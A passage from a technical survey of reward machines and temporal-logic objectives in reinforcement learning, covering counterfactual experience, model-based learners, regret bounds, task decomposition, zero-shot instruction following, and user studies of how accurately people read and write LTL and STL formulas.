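| Nothing happens, has coffee | 0 | 0.10 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, no coffee | 0 | 0.90 |
| Agent breaks a decoration, has coffee | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent delivers coffee | 1 | 1.00 |

Breaking a decoration earns one of the largest bonuses in the table. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they can't give good and bad endings different potentials because the guarantee about optimal policies requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

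The oddity cancels out in the long run because the discounted bonuses always add up to 0.9, whether the agent breaks a decoration on its first step or wanders forever and collects 0.09 per step. A delivery in eight steps returns 0.9 + 0.48 = 1.38, which is more than either. Early in training, though, an agent whose estimates start at 0 receives 0.9 at once for breaking something and only 0.09 for walking on. Toro Icarte and colleagues started their tabular agents with estimates of 2, which no return in this errand exceeds, and that should encourage an agent to try the alternatives.

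The minus sign in the potential is a design choice that gives the agent slightly more reward for waiting with coffee than for waiting without it. Allchin's shaping term, which helped recurrent agents so much, used the values without the minus sign. In the coffee errand, that version would penalize the agent by 0.9 or 1 for a breakage and by a little for every idle step. Both versions ignore distance, so the potentials are the same whether the coffee is three or three hundred squares away.

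### The founding experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with the baseline in four environments. In the office gridworld, the agent alternated between delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations. Over 60 runs, the median learner with counterfactual experience quickly reached optimal performance on all four tasks, far ahead of the baseline. Its lead was smaller when the only task was the hardest one, delivering both coffee and mail. The larger lead with four tasks is expected, because each step then also produces records for the machines of the other three.

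The second environment, modelled on the game Minecraft, has ten tasks, such as making a bridge from iron and wood. The tasks are longer and the rewards rarer. The gap was much larger over ten random maps, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe plain Q-learning as hopeless there. In the water world, the agent steers a ball in a box and must touch moving balls of other colours in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the learners used neural networks. Counterfactual experience again led to the best policies, both on ten tasks together and on a single strict sequence of red, green and blue.

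The most striking result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. It had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, A and B, and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. With counterfactual experience, DDPG completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training, averaged over 20 runs. Plain DDPG on the product process was still no better than random after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days to run. A robot that stumbles back to A when it should be heading for B earns nothing, but with counterfactual experience from the other machine state, the robot can still learn that reaching A is valuable at other times.

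These comparisons hold the number of environment steps equal, but not the amount of computation. At each step in the water world, for example, the baseline learned from 32 stored records, and the counterfactual learner from 32 for each machine state. Extra updates could therefore explain part of the gap in some experiments. They probably don't explain the HalfCheetah result, because replaying experience more often doesn't help much when that experience rarely contains a reward.

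The extra updates also take time:

| Experiment | Baseline | With counterfactual experience |
|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours |
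| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours |

This is a good trade on a physical robot, where steps are slow and wear out the hardware, but it may not be in a fast simulator. In the same time, the baseline could take almost five times as many steps in the single-task office and 38 times as many in the Minecraft-like world with ten tasks. With neural networks and one task, the difference nearly disappears because the graphics processor handles the larger batches in parallel.

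Reward shaping was less reliable. It helped both the baseline and the counterfactual learner in the two gridworlds, but it didn't help in the continuous environments, and it made every method worse in the water world with ten tasks.

Toro Icarte and colleagues deliberately designed a second HalfCheetah task to make counterfactual experience fail. The robot has to reach a distant point F, and the reward machine is a chain of six states that advances as the robot passes B, C, D, E and F. Only reaching F earns the reward of 1,000. Imagining other machine states doesn't make that reward more common, because the robot has to be at F to earn it from any of them. Some runs with counterfactual experience learned to reach F in 120 steps, but the method was unreliable, and a hierarchical learner that trained on each stage separately did best. How much counterfactual experience helps therefore depends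 on how often the agent, while failing at one stage, does something useful for another.

### Learning the environment only once

Counterfactual experience exploits the fact that the environment's behaviour doesn't depend on the machine state. A learner that builds an explicit model of the environment can exploit the same fact more directly. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, start from R-Max, an algorithm that assumes the best about every action until it has tried it a set number of times, and then plans with the probabilities it has estimated. On the product process, R-Max has to do this separately for every machine state. Their algorithm, QR-Max, splits the transition probabilities into two factors:

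p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(u′ | u, s′).

It estimates the first factor once and reuses it in every machine state. If the machine is deterministic, one observation of each combination of u and s′ is enough to determine the second factor.

With |S| environment states, |U| machine states, |A| actions and m trials, R-Max needs about |S||U||A|m observations and QR-Max needs about |S||A|m + |S||U|. On a grid of 225 squares with four moves, eight machine states and the 39 trials used in the experiments, R-Max needs about 280,800 observations and QR-Max about 36,900. Trapasso and colleagues also prove a PAC guarantee for QR-Max, in which the number of steps with a clearly suboptimal policy grows with the smaller count.

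QR-Max receives the current machine state but not the machine's rules. A variant also receives the rules and adds counterfactual experience. The table gives the average number of training steps, in thousands, that each learner needed to match an optimal policy on five office tasks. The maps range from 12 by 9 to 15 by 15 squares.

| Learner | Knows the machine's rules | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
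| Q-learning on the product | No | 485 | 978 | 1,820 |
| Q-learning for reward machines | Yes | 137 | 283 | 480 |
| R-Max on the product | No | 137 | 308 | 568 |
| R-Max with counterfactual experience | Yes | 27 | 60 | 98 |
| QR-Max | No | 31 | 69 | 116 |
| QR-Max with counterfactual experience | Yes | 7 | 16 | 25 |

All six learners have the same objective and see the same state, so this is a fair test of whether structure helps, and it clearly does. Knowing the rules cuts the number of steps for Q-learning by a factor of about 3.5 to 4. For the two model-based algorithms, the paper's text reports a gain from the rules of 10 to 50 times, but the averages in its tables give about 4 to 6 times.

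QR-Max without the rules needs almost as few steps as R-Max with the rules, which makes sense because both learn each combination of square and move once instead of once per machine state. The further large gain from adding the rules to QR-Max is odd, though, because QR-Max already shares the environment model and needs only one observation for each part of the machine.

That gain may arise because the algorithm counts each real step several times. With one state for each stage of a task and one for its successful end, the machines for the five tasks should need 3, 3, 5, 5 and 9 states. Knowing the rules reduced the training steps by similar factors, about 3, 3, 5, 5 and 10, with nearly the same figures on all three maps. Trapasso and colleagues write that they update on counterfactual experience in the same way as on real experience. If those updates include the visit counts for the environment,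 each real step counts as three to nine trials, and the algorithm reaches its threshold of 39 after 13 real trials or fewer. It would then plan from less evidence, which was evidently enough on these maps. Lowering the threshold might have achieved much the same without the rules, since Trapasso and colleagues report that training time grows roughly in proportion to it. The last row of the table is therefore weak evidence for the value of knowing the machine.

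Good exploration can also matter more than using the reward machine's structure. In a maze with two coffee machines, delivering coffee from the nearer one earned a reward of 1, and from the other 1,000. Q-learning for reward machines, which uses that structure but explores mostly by occasional random moves, took 9.9 million steps to learn the best policy because it kept settling for the nearer coffee. R-Max, which ignores the structure but sets out to try everything, took 82,000 steps, less than a hundredth as many. QR-Max took 20,150.

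Trapasso and colleagues extend QR-Max to continuous states by grouping similar states into buckets. This version came close to optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a DQN with the same inputs needed more than 500. The two learners differ in how they represent states as well as in their use of structure, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### What the regret bounds prove

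Theorists usually measure learning speed by regret, the reward an agent loses while it is learning. For an agent that runs for T steps without resets,

Regret(T) = T g\* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where g\* is the best possible long-run average reward. Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, give an algorithm for an agent that sees the machine state but knows neither the machine's rules nor the environment's probabilities. For deterministic machines, their bound on its regret over long runs is lower than the bound for UCRL2, a standard algorithm run on the product, by a factor of at least √|U|. With nine machine states, that is a factor of 3.

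In favourable cases the factor rises to |U|^1.5, or 27 for nine states. The example is a machine whose states form a ring, where each event moves it one place clockwise or anticlockwise. Regret bounds usually grow with the time needed to get from any state to any other, and crossing the ring takes many moves. But one step of the environment can only move the machine to a neighbouring state, so the new bound depends on the much shorter time needed to get between neighbours.

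Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, consider episodes of H steps and an agent that knows the machine. The machine's transitions can be random. For example, when a robot arrives to collect an item, there may be a one in five chance that the item isn't ready. The main term of their regret bound is √(H|S||A|T), up to logarithmic factors. This term doesn't depend on |U|, the number of machine states, so the bound is hardly larger for a machine with 100 states than for one with two. They contrast this with a lower bound of √(H|U||S||A|T) for a standard algorithm on the product.

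A lower bound of this kind shows only that some environment with |U||S| states is that hard to learn. For agents that run without resets, Bourel and colleagues point out that the environments in the standard proof are not products of a smaller environment and a machine, so the bound doesn't carry over to reward machines. The theorems therefore establish better guarantees for learners that use the structure, but they don't prove that a learner which ignores it must do worse.

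The guarantees also take effect late. Lin and Zhang's main term dominates only once T exceeds H³|S|³|A|². In their largest test, a 5-by-5 warehouse with five actions and 15 steps per episode, that threshold is 1.3 billion steps. Their experiments are more encouraging. Over 16 runs per setting, their algorithm had lower regret than a standard algorithm on the product in all three warehouses, and the gap grew with the size of the warehouse. They also compared it with the earlier algorithms of Bourel and colleagues in a task about swimming up and down a river. It had no obvious advantage in the smallest version, but its advantage grew in the larger ones.

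### Disclosure or automata?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that automata are responsible for the benefit. The reward code with the variable *has_coffee* gives the same rewards as the coffee reward machine. A learner with access to that code could reuse the real step from square 1 to the office, set *has_coffee* to true, run the code again and get a reward of 1. It would make exactly the same updates as the learner with the reward machine. On this view, the benefit comes from showing the agent how its reward works, and an automaton is just one way to write that down.

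Several results support the sceptic. One comes from *About Time* (2025), which adds clocks to reward machines so that a task can require an agent to pick up a passenger within a time limit. It tested counterfactual experience that kept the machine state fixed and varied only the clock readings and the delays. This led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in a taxi task and an icy gridworld. Relabelling therefore depends on the learner being able to change the remembered quantity and recompute the reward, and a clock reading works as well as a machine state.

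The benefit can also come from showing the learner parts of the reward that an ordinary reward machine hides. Hindsight experience replay is an older technique in which a robot that misses its target learns from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the target. To use it, the learner must know how the goal depends on the target's position, which a reward machine usually hides inside the labelling function. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) write such conditions into the task formula as arithmetic, for example that the squared distance to the target is less than r². In continuous control tasks with complex goals, combining hindsight replay with counterfactual experience did better than counterfactual experience alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that hindsight replay can't express loops or "reach this while avoiding that", while counterfactual experience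 doesn't generalise to goals the agent has never seen.

Lin and Zhang give the most general argument for disclosure. They prove that an agent can explore without any reward until it has a good enough model of the environment, and then compute a near-optimal policy for any history-dependent reward it is given, whether or not that reward comes from an automaton. The number of exploratory episodes is of the order of |S|⁵|A|³H²G²/ε², where G is the largest possible return and ε the tolerance. This guarantee is more theoretical than practical, since for the 5 by 5 warehouse with G = 1 and ε = 0.1 it requires about 27 trillion episodes, before constants and logarithms.

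But the theorem assumes that the agent has a planner that can find a good policy once it knows the environment and the reward, and reward machines make this condition easier to meet. Such a planner may not be available for an arbitrary function of the history, but with a reward machine, ordinary value iteration on the product process solves the planning problem exactly.

Relabelling has a similar requirement. If a learner has the reward only as a function of whole histories, it can attach a real step to any invented history and compute the reward, but it has no guide to which histories are worth inventing. A reward machine supplies a short, complete list of them. For the stack machines of Varricchione and colleagues, the list would be too long. If a stack can hold four different symbols and gains at most one per step, it has about 1.5 trillion possible contents after 20 steps, and no learner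 can make an update for each of them.

The sceptic is therefore right about the source of the gain, and in small problems the reward code would work just as well. An automaton discloses the reward's structure in a form that a learning algorithm can use without further thought from the designer. Its states are already listed and its transitions are explicit, so shaping and exact planning follow mechanically. A programmer who kept the reward's memory in a few clearly separated variables would provide nearly the same thing.

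### When the agent has to find the machine

The learners discussed so far either know the machine or at least see its current state. QR-Max and the algorithm of Bourel and colleagues start without the machine's rules, but something outside the agent reports the machine state at every step, which solves the hardest part of the problem. An agent that can't see that state faces a partially observed environment. Trapasso and colleagues put this case outside their scope. Bourel and colleagues leave it to future work, though they mention an existing algorithm for environments with a hidden automaton. That algorithm has a polynomial sample bound, but they describe the bound as prohibitively large.

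In practice, agents infer the machine while they learn the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes the usual loop. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and trains with Q-learning for reward machines as if the guess were right. It stores the sequences of labels and rewards it encounters. When a sequence contradicts the guess, a constraint solver looks for a smallest machine that fits the stored sequences, and training continues with that machine. In the limit, the loop converges to an optimal policy.

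Before the limit, the inferred machine can be wrong, and counterfactual experience then spreads errors across all machine states as efficiently as it would spread correct information. Noisy rewards, which can inflate the inferred machine, make this worse. The agent must also find rewards before it can infer a machine from them. In the HalfCheetah lap task, plain DDPG never got beyond random behaviour, and an agent exploring in the same way would have had little evidence for inferring the machine that made the task learnable. Counterfactual experience may therefore help most on tasks where an agent is least able to infer the machine itself.

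The method that Toro Icarte and colleagues tested against LSTM agents avoids that difficulty because it fits the machine to labels, which an agent can observe without earning any reward. But a fair account of sample efficiency should count the method's 200,000 steps of initial random experience, as well as the designer's work when a person supplies the machine.

All these methods start from a hand-written labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that nobody knows how to learn a machine and its labelling function together, or what the next machine state should be when an event detector is known to fail sometimes. If the detector misses the coffee on one step, the baseline stores one false record, while the learner that uses counterfactual experience can store false records for several machine states at once.

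## Splitting tasks into parts and reusing them

A learner that knows the reward machine's rules can reuse one step of experience in several machine states. It can also use the rules to split the task into parts. Each edge between machine states marks a change that matters to the reward, such as getting coffee, so the learner can train a separate policy to bring about each change and might reuse those policies in other tasks.

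### One policy per edge

Toro Icarte and colleagues build on the options framework, a standard approach to hierarchical reinforcement learning. An option is a policy together with the set of states where the agent may start it and a rule for when it stops. Their method creates one option for every edge from one machine state to another, and one for staying in the same state. For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, this gives nine options:

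| Machine state | Options |
|---|---|
| Nothing collected | Get coffee; get mail; stay |
| Coffee only | Get mail; stay |
| Mail only | Get coffee; stay |
| Both | Go to the office; stay |

A higher-level policy chooses among the options for the current machine state. The agent follows the chosen option until the machine state changes, and then the policy chooses again. The higher-level policy learns from the task's reward. Each option learns from that reward plus a bonus (1 in the gridworld experiments) when the machine makes the intended transition. Counterfactual experience lets every option learn from every step, including steps the agent took while following another option.

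The split makes learning easier because an agent that has never delivered anything can still earn a bonus for fetching coffee. The designer can also remove useless options. Without the four "stay" options, the higher-level policy's only real choice is whether to get the coffee or the mail first.

### The nearest coffee

The bonus teaches an option to finish as soon as possible, wherever that leaves the agent. Suppose an office has two coffee stations. One is 2 steps from the agent's start and 10 from the office, and the other is 4 steps from the start and 3 from the office. With γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows:

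| | Station near the start | Station near the office |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to get coffee | 2 | 4 |
| Discounted bonus for getting coffee | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Steps to deliver it | 12 | 7 |
| Discounted reward for delivery | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The coffee option learns to use the station near the start. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because "get coffee" is its only useful option and always leads to the same station. However long it trains, the agent will take 12 steps when 7 would be enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call such options myopic.

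An option trained with a fixed bonus ignores what comes next, so it is easy to reuse but can be suboptimal. One remedy is to replace the bonus with the value of the state in which the option ends. Once the agent has coffee, this value is 0.39 at the station near the start and 0.81 at the farther one. Discounting for the steps to each station gives 0.31 and 0.53, so the option now correctly goes to the farther one. But its policy now depends on where the coffee has to go, and it may be wrong for a task that takes coffee somewhere else.

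Another remedy is a machine with a separate state for coffee from each station. The agent would then have two coffee options, and the higher-level policy could learn which is better. The errand's reward doesn't depend on which station the coffee came from, so the smallest machine merges the two states. The best machine for splitting up a task can therefore be larger than the smallest one that expresses its reward.

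### Faster at first, worse in the end

The experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues mostly fit this analysis. The hierarchical learner beat the standard algorithm run on the product process in every environment. In the office gridworld and on the ten water-world tasks, it learned faster at first than the learner that used only counterfactual experience, but it settled on a worse policy.

The hierarchical learner can be myopic even without a choice of where to go next. When the simulated HalfCheetah robot had to run back and forth between two points, this learner completed about six laps per episode, against nine for the learner that used counterfactual experience alone. Its options drove the robot at full speed to each point, so the robot overshot and had to brake before turning round, whereas the other learner slowed down in advance.

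The results reversed when the robot had to run past four intermediate points to a distant goal. Reaching each point quickly is also a good way to reach the next one, so splitting the task barely worsens the solution, and the options provide a learning signal at every point. The hierarchical learner reached the goal in fewer than 90 steps, while counterfactual experience alone took 120 in some runs.

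### Instructions the agent has never seen

To take on new tasks without retraining, an agent needs a policy that can handle unfamiliar automaton edges. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train one policy that receives a list of stages, each with labels to reach and labels to avoid. They train it on random lists that gradually become harder. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for reaching something it should avoid.

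Given a new LTL formula, a program converts it to a Büchi automaton and searches the automaton for paths that can satisfy the formula. Each path becomes a list of stages. The agent's value function estimates how well the agent would do on each list. The agent follows the list with the highest estimate and chooses again when the automaton changes state. The policy also receives the later stages as input, so the agent can prepare for them. In the office with two coffee stations, the agent could go to a different station for "coffee, then office" than for "coffee" alone.

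Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action, which gives the policy the rewritten formula, and with GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that pursues one subgoal at a time. Each agent trained for 15 million steps and then received complex formulas without further training. The table averages their results over five formulas in a grid of letters and six in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among coloured zones. The step counts include only successful episodes.

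| Method | Letters: success | Letters: steps | ZoneEnv: success | ZoneEnv: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.62 | 30 | 0.62 | 334 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 | 17 | 0.87 | 347 |
| DeepLTL | 0.99 | 10 | 0.93 | 227 |

DeepLTL's main advantage over GCRL-LTL is that it finishes tasks in fewer steps, as one would expect if looking ahead helps the agent choose better routes. On one formula that both methods always satisfied, DeepLTL took 9.5 steps and GCRL-LTL took 25.6.

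In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach, in which the policy is given only the current stage. They reason that a policy given whole lists may do badly on lists longer than those it was trained on. On their harder formulas, their method, GenZ-LTL, succeeded in 95% of episodes in the grid of letters, compared with 76% for DeepLTL, and in 98% in ZoneEnv, compared with 87%. They concede that solving one subgoal at a time can miss a solution that exists.

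Unlike DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL also treats the things to avoid as hard constraints and simplifies the robot's sensor readings so that the policy sees only what to reach and what to avoid, whatever their colours. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tests GenZ-LTL with and without this simplification. It also introduces StructLTL, a successor to DeepLTL that focuses on the current stage but can take later ones into account.

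In their version of ZoneEnv, all green zones disappear for the rest of the episode when the robot first enters a purple zone. Three of their eight finite tasks there require planning around this. The table gives average success rates for those three tasks and for the other five.

| Method | Stages the policy sees | Planning unnecessary | Planning necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | Current | 0.96 | 0.55 |
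| GenZ-LTL, full sensor readings | Current | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| DeepLTL | All | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| StructLTL | All | 0.96 | 0.93 |

With full sensor readings, GenZ-LTL did about as well as DeepLTL on the first group, so at least part of its advantage probably comes from the simplified input rather than from ignoring later stages. On the second group, both versions of GenZ-LTL did badly. When the instruction was to visit purple and green in either order, GenZ-LTL succeeded 51% of the time, about as often as if it had picked the order at random, while StructLTL succeeded 95% of the time.

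Jackermeier and colleagues designed the trap to test planning, so these results don't show how often myopia matters in practice. Where planning was unnecessary, GenZ-LTL was also faster than StructLTL, averaging 140 steps compared with 163. But a version of StructLTL that saw only the current stage learned quickly and then levelled off below the full version, as happened in the experiments with options.

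### A language for the parts

Expressive power matters here in a more practical way than in the impossibility theorems. Each edge of a finite automaton can be defined by listing the labels that trigger it, but to carry out a new edge, an agent needs a description that shows what that edge has in common with familiar ones.

StructLTL describes each edge with a short logical formula, while DeepLTL lists every set of propositions that triggers it. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the formula "a and not c" replaces a list of four sets. Jackermeier and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated warehouse where an agent carries crates and vases. In training, the agents met combinations of at most two conditions, such as holding a crate in region A. The test tasks required three at once, such as holding both a crate and a vase in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 92% of episodes on average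 and DeepLTL in 41%.

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks that involve groups of objects, such as "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". An ordinary reward machine has a separate proposition for each checkpoint, so it needs a state for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited, which is 4 states for two checkpoints and 64 for six. A first-order reward machine can label an edge "all yellow" or "any blue", so it needs only one state for the yellow stage, however many checkpoints there are.

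Because the agent still has to know which checkpoints it has visited, Ardon and colleagues add one bit per yellow checkpoint to what it sees during that stage. Six bits have 64 possible values, so the policy must handle as many situations as before. However, the diagram is smaller, and the agent needs fewer policies because their method trains one for each machine state.

A smaller diagram is also easier to infer from experience. Ardon and colleagues compared their method with one that infers ordinary reward machines, in a gridworld with 12 runs per method. For visiting two yellow checkpoints and then the goal, the final search for a machine took 1.0 seconds, compared with 16.3 for an ordinary reward machine. For a longer task with both "any" and "all", it took 12.8 seconds, while the search for an ordinary machine timed out after an hour. When the two kinds of machine had the same number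 of states, the times were almost equal. On the simplest task, an agent with a recurrent network and no machine quickly reached a high return but never found the best policy.

They then reused the machine and policies from the task with two yellow checkpoints in environments with four and six checkpoints. They retrained only the policy for visiting the checkpoints and kept the one for going to the goal. This was much faster than learning from scratch, although the comparison overstates the benefit of reuse because the agent that started from scratch also had to infer the machine. When they retrained both policies, the benefit was moderate with four checkpoints and marginal with six. A single policy that took the machine state as an input did not transfer at all. Separate policies therefore made reuse possible, but much of the saving came from knowing which policy to keep.

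### Combining values instead of policies

An agent can also use the parts of a task to guide its learning without acting on them one at a time. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns to detect propositions from recorded trajectories labelled for each proposition, so it needs no hand-written labelling function. It also learns two value functions per proposition, which estimate how close it is to making the proposition true or false.

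For a new reward machine, the agent combines these estimates. The value of reaching "a or b" is the larger of the two separate values, and the value of reaching "a and b" is the smaller. The value of being in environment state s and machine state u is then approximately

V(s, u) ≈ max V_φ(s) · [r + γv(u′)],

where the maximum runs over the edges leaving u. V_φ(s) is the estimated value of satisfying the edge's condition φ, r is the edge's reward, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state that ignores where the agent is. With five propositions, ten value functions are enough to estimate values for about 4.3 billion logically different conditions.

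These estimates can be wrong. A red circle and a blue triangle nearby make a red triangle seem close even if there isn't one. The estimates are also myopic, and would at first draw the coffee agent to the station near its start. But Li and colleagues use them only to shape the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and train a new policy on the whole task. Further training can therefore correct the mistake, which isn't possible with fixed options. But unlike DeepLTL, this method requires training again for every new task.

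The experiments covered seven tasks in a gridworld and a simulated robot environment with drawers and boxes, with five training runs per task. The table gives average returns for five of the seven tasks. The imitation baseline learned to copy the recorded actions in each trajectory, given a formula describing that trajectory.

| Task | Recorded trajectories | Full method | Without shaping | Imitation |
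|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in a loop | 0.04 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0.03 |
| Visit six objects, respecting an order of colours | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.84 |
| Lift the red box and hold it | 41.7 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The imitation baseline is weak in the gridworld, where a random policy produced the recordings, and it earns nearly the same returns as the recorded trajectories. A better comparison is with a model that was given the test tasks in advance. It learned to predict their rewards from the same recordings and then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, but it never earned a positive average return. The recordings contained few successes at whole tasks but many examples of their parts. The full method learned to pick up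 three boxes in turn, although no recorded trajectory involved more than one box.

### Lists, options and plain language

A task can be split into parts without an automaton. In the options framework, for example, a designer can write down directly where each option starts and stops. A reward machine supplies these starting and stopping points automatically and also determines which options can follow one another.

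A list of subgoals is simpler still. In 2017 Jacob Andreas and colleagues described tasks in a Minecraft-like world by such lists, which they called sketches. To make a bridge, the agent gets iron, gets wood and uses the factory. The agent could collect the iron and wood in either order, but the list puts iron first, even if the agent is standing next to the wood. When Toro Icarte and colleagues turned these tasks into reward machines, they removed the unnecessary orderings. Covering every order with lists soon becomes impractical, since five items require 120 lists, while a single reward machine can cover them all with 32 states.

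Loops and branches are harder to express as lists. If a robot should run laps for as long as it can, the list has no fixed end, whereas a reward machine can return to an earlier state. If a request for coffee may or may not arrive, the right next step depends on an event outside the agent's control, and a fixed list can't allow for both cases.

Yet the agents in DeepLTL and StructLTL act on lists. The automata generate the alternative lists, track progress and supply a new list when something changes. A program with loops and conditions could do the same.

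Instructions in ordinary language are the most flexible alternative. Li and colleagues object that models trained to turn them directly into actions need enormous datasets and struggle with long or unfamiliar tasks. They also mention systems in which a language model splits the task into steps and the agent carries them out. Such a planner could handle ordered steps, loops and branches if it kept track of what the agent had done, and a language model could also write the automaton. Neither Li and colleagues nor the studies of DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL, StructLTL and first-order reward machines included a language-model planner among their baselines. Their results are good evidence for splitting a task into explicit parts and tracking the agent's progress, but they don't show whether an automaton does this better than a capable language model.

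## Whether people can read and check an automaton-based objective

Designers also recommend reward machines and logical formulas because people can inspect them. They usually call this "interpretability", a word that combines three separate claims: that people can read the objective and predict what it rewards, that software can check it, and that it rewards what its author wanted. Anyone can follow the six rows of the coffee reward machine in the first section, and a simple search confirms that every state is reachable. But it is still the wrong objective if the designer wanted the agent to protect the decorations even when it can't reach the office without damaging them.

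### Reading and writing short formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL. Nobody else in the partly trained audience noticed it. They surveyed students on an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. Participants described short formulas about three coloured lights in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether sequences satisfied given formulas. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later gave similar questions to other groups and included LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL.

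| Group | People | Errors describing formulas | Errors writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on an LTLf course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at an LTLf symposium | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
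| Embedded-systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |

These figures probably overstate how often people get ordinary formulas wrong, because the researchers chose questions that earlier participants had gotten wrong. The groups also answered different sets of questions. But every group made more errors writing formulas than reading them, and anyone who specifies an objective this way has to write them.

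Scores also depend on students' background. The 2023 students on the LTLf course had also taken the earlier LTL survey and got 92% of its questions right. The embedded-systems students got 64% right on nearly the same questions. Both groups answered after one lecture.

The most common writing error in the 2022 study was leaving out an "always" (G). This is easy to do in the coffee formula, whose last part is G(coffee → G(office ↔ final)). Without the first G, the condition applies only if the agent picks up coffee on its first step, which can't happen in the corridor. The rest of the formula stays true after a delivery as long as the agent breaks nothing, so if the episode continues, the machine gives a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, the return rises from 0.48 to 4.78.

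Readers had the most trouble with "until". The formula ¬office U coffee means that the agent stays out of the office until it gets coffee, and that it does eventually get coffee. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 missed the second requirement in a formula of this kind.

Some participants wrote G red U ¬red for a light that is on and later goes off. If red is on at the first step, the formula requires it to stay on forever and also to go off. Even Greenman and colleagues, who study these mistakes, are not quite right to call the formula unsatisfiable, since any sequence in which red is off at the first step satisfies it.

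### Judging everything a formula allows

Deciding whether a formula is good enough to use is harder than translating it, because it requires considering every behaviour the formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can refer to numerical quantities and time windows. They showed 62 participants, some of them trained in formal methods, a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a formula that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey it.

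Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 cases were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were right more than half the time about valid formulas but less than half the time about formulas that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who reported it were about as confident when wrong as when right.

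Siu and colleagues also showed the formulas to some participants as symbols, to others as indented English text, and to others as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain people's mistakes.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. They gave 55 adults a similar game with longer formulas and two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw paths that obeyed the formula before they answered, either three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. One of these groups also had software that rejected any path that broke the formula. Accuracy was 66% without the software and 67% with it, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing. These differences were not statistically significant,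 and drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent.

Participants without the software often misread the formula, since 34% of the paths they drew broke it. But when a formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. After finding three winning paths, they concluded that no losing path existed.

These results fit poorly with how researchers describe their formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Reward machine researchers make similar claims. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes the structure of a reward machine as interpretable, and *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) describes the machines as interpretable specifications.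 Both papers list the questions their experiments address, and none of those questions concerns human readers.

The studies of temporal logic do not establish whether people can check reward machines, because no participant saw one. Decision trees were the closest format tested, and a small state diagram may be easier to follow than either a tree or a formula with 50 symbols. Participants also had to consider every possible plan, which is harder than recognising what task a diagram describes. That test is still the relevant one if people read the objective to find out whether it is safe to train an agent on it.

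### What software can check

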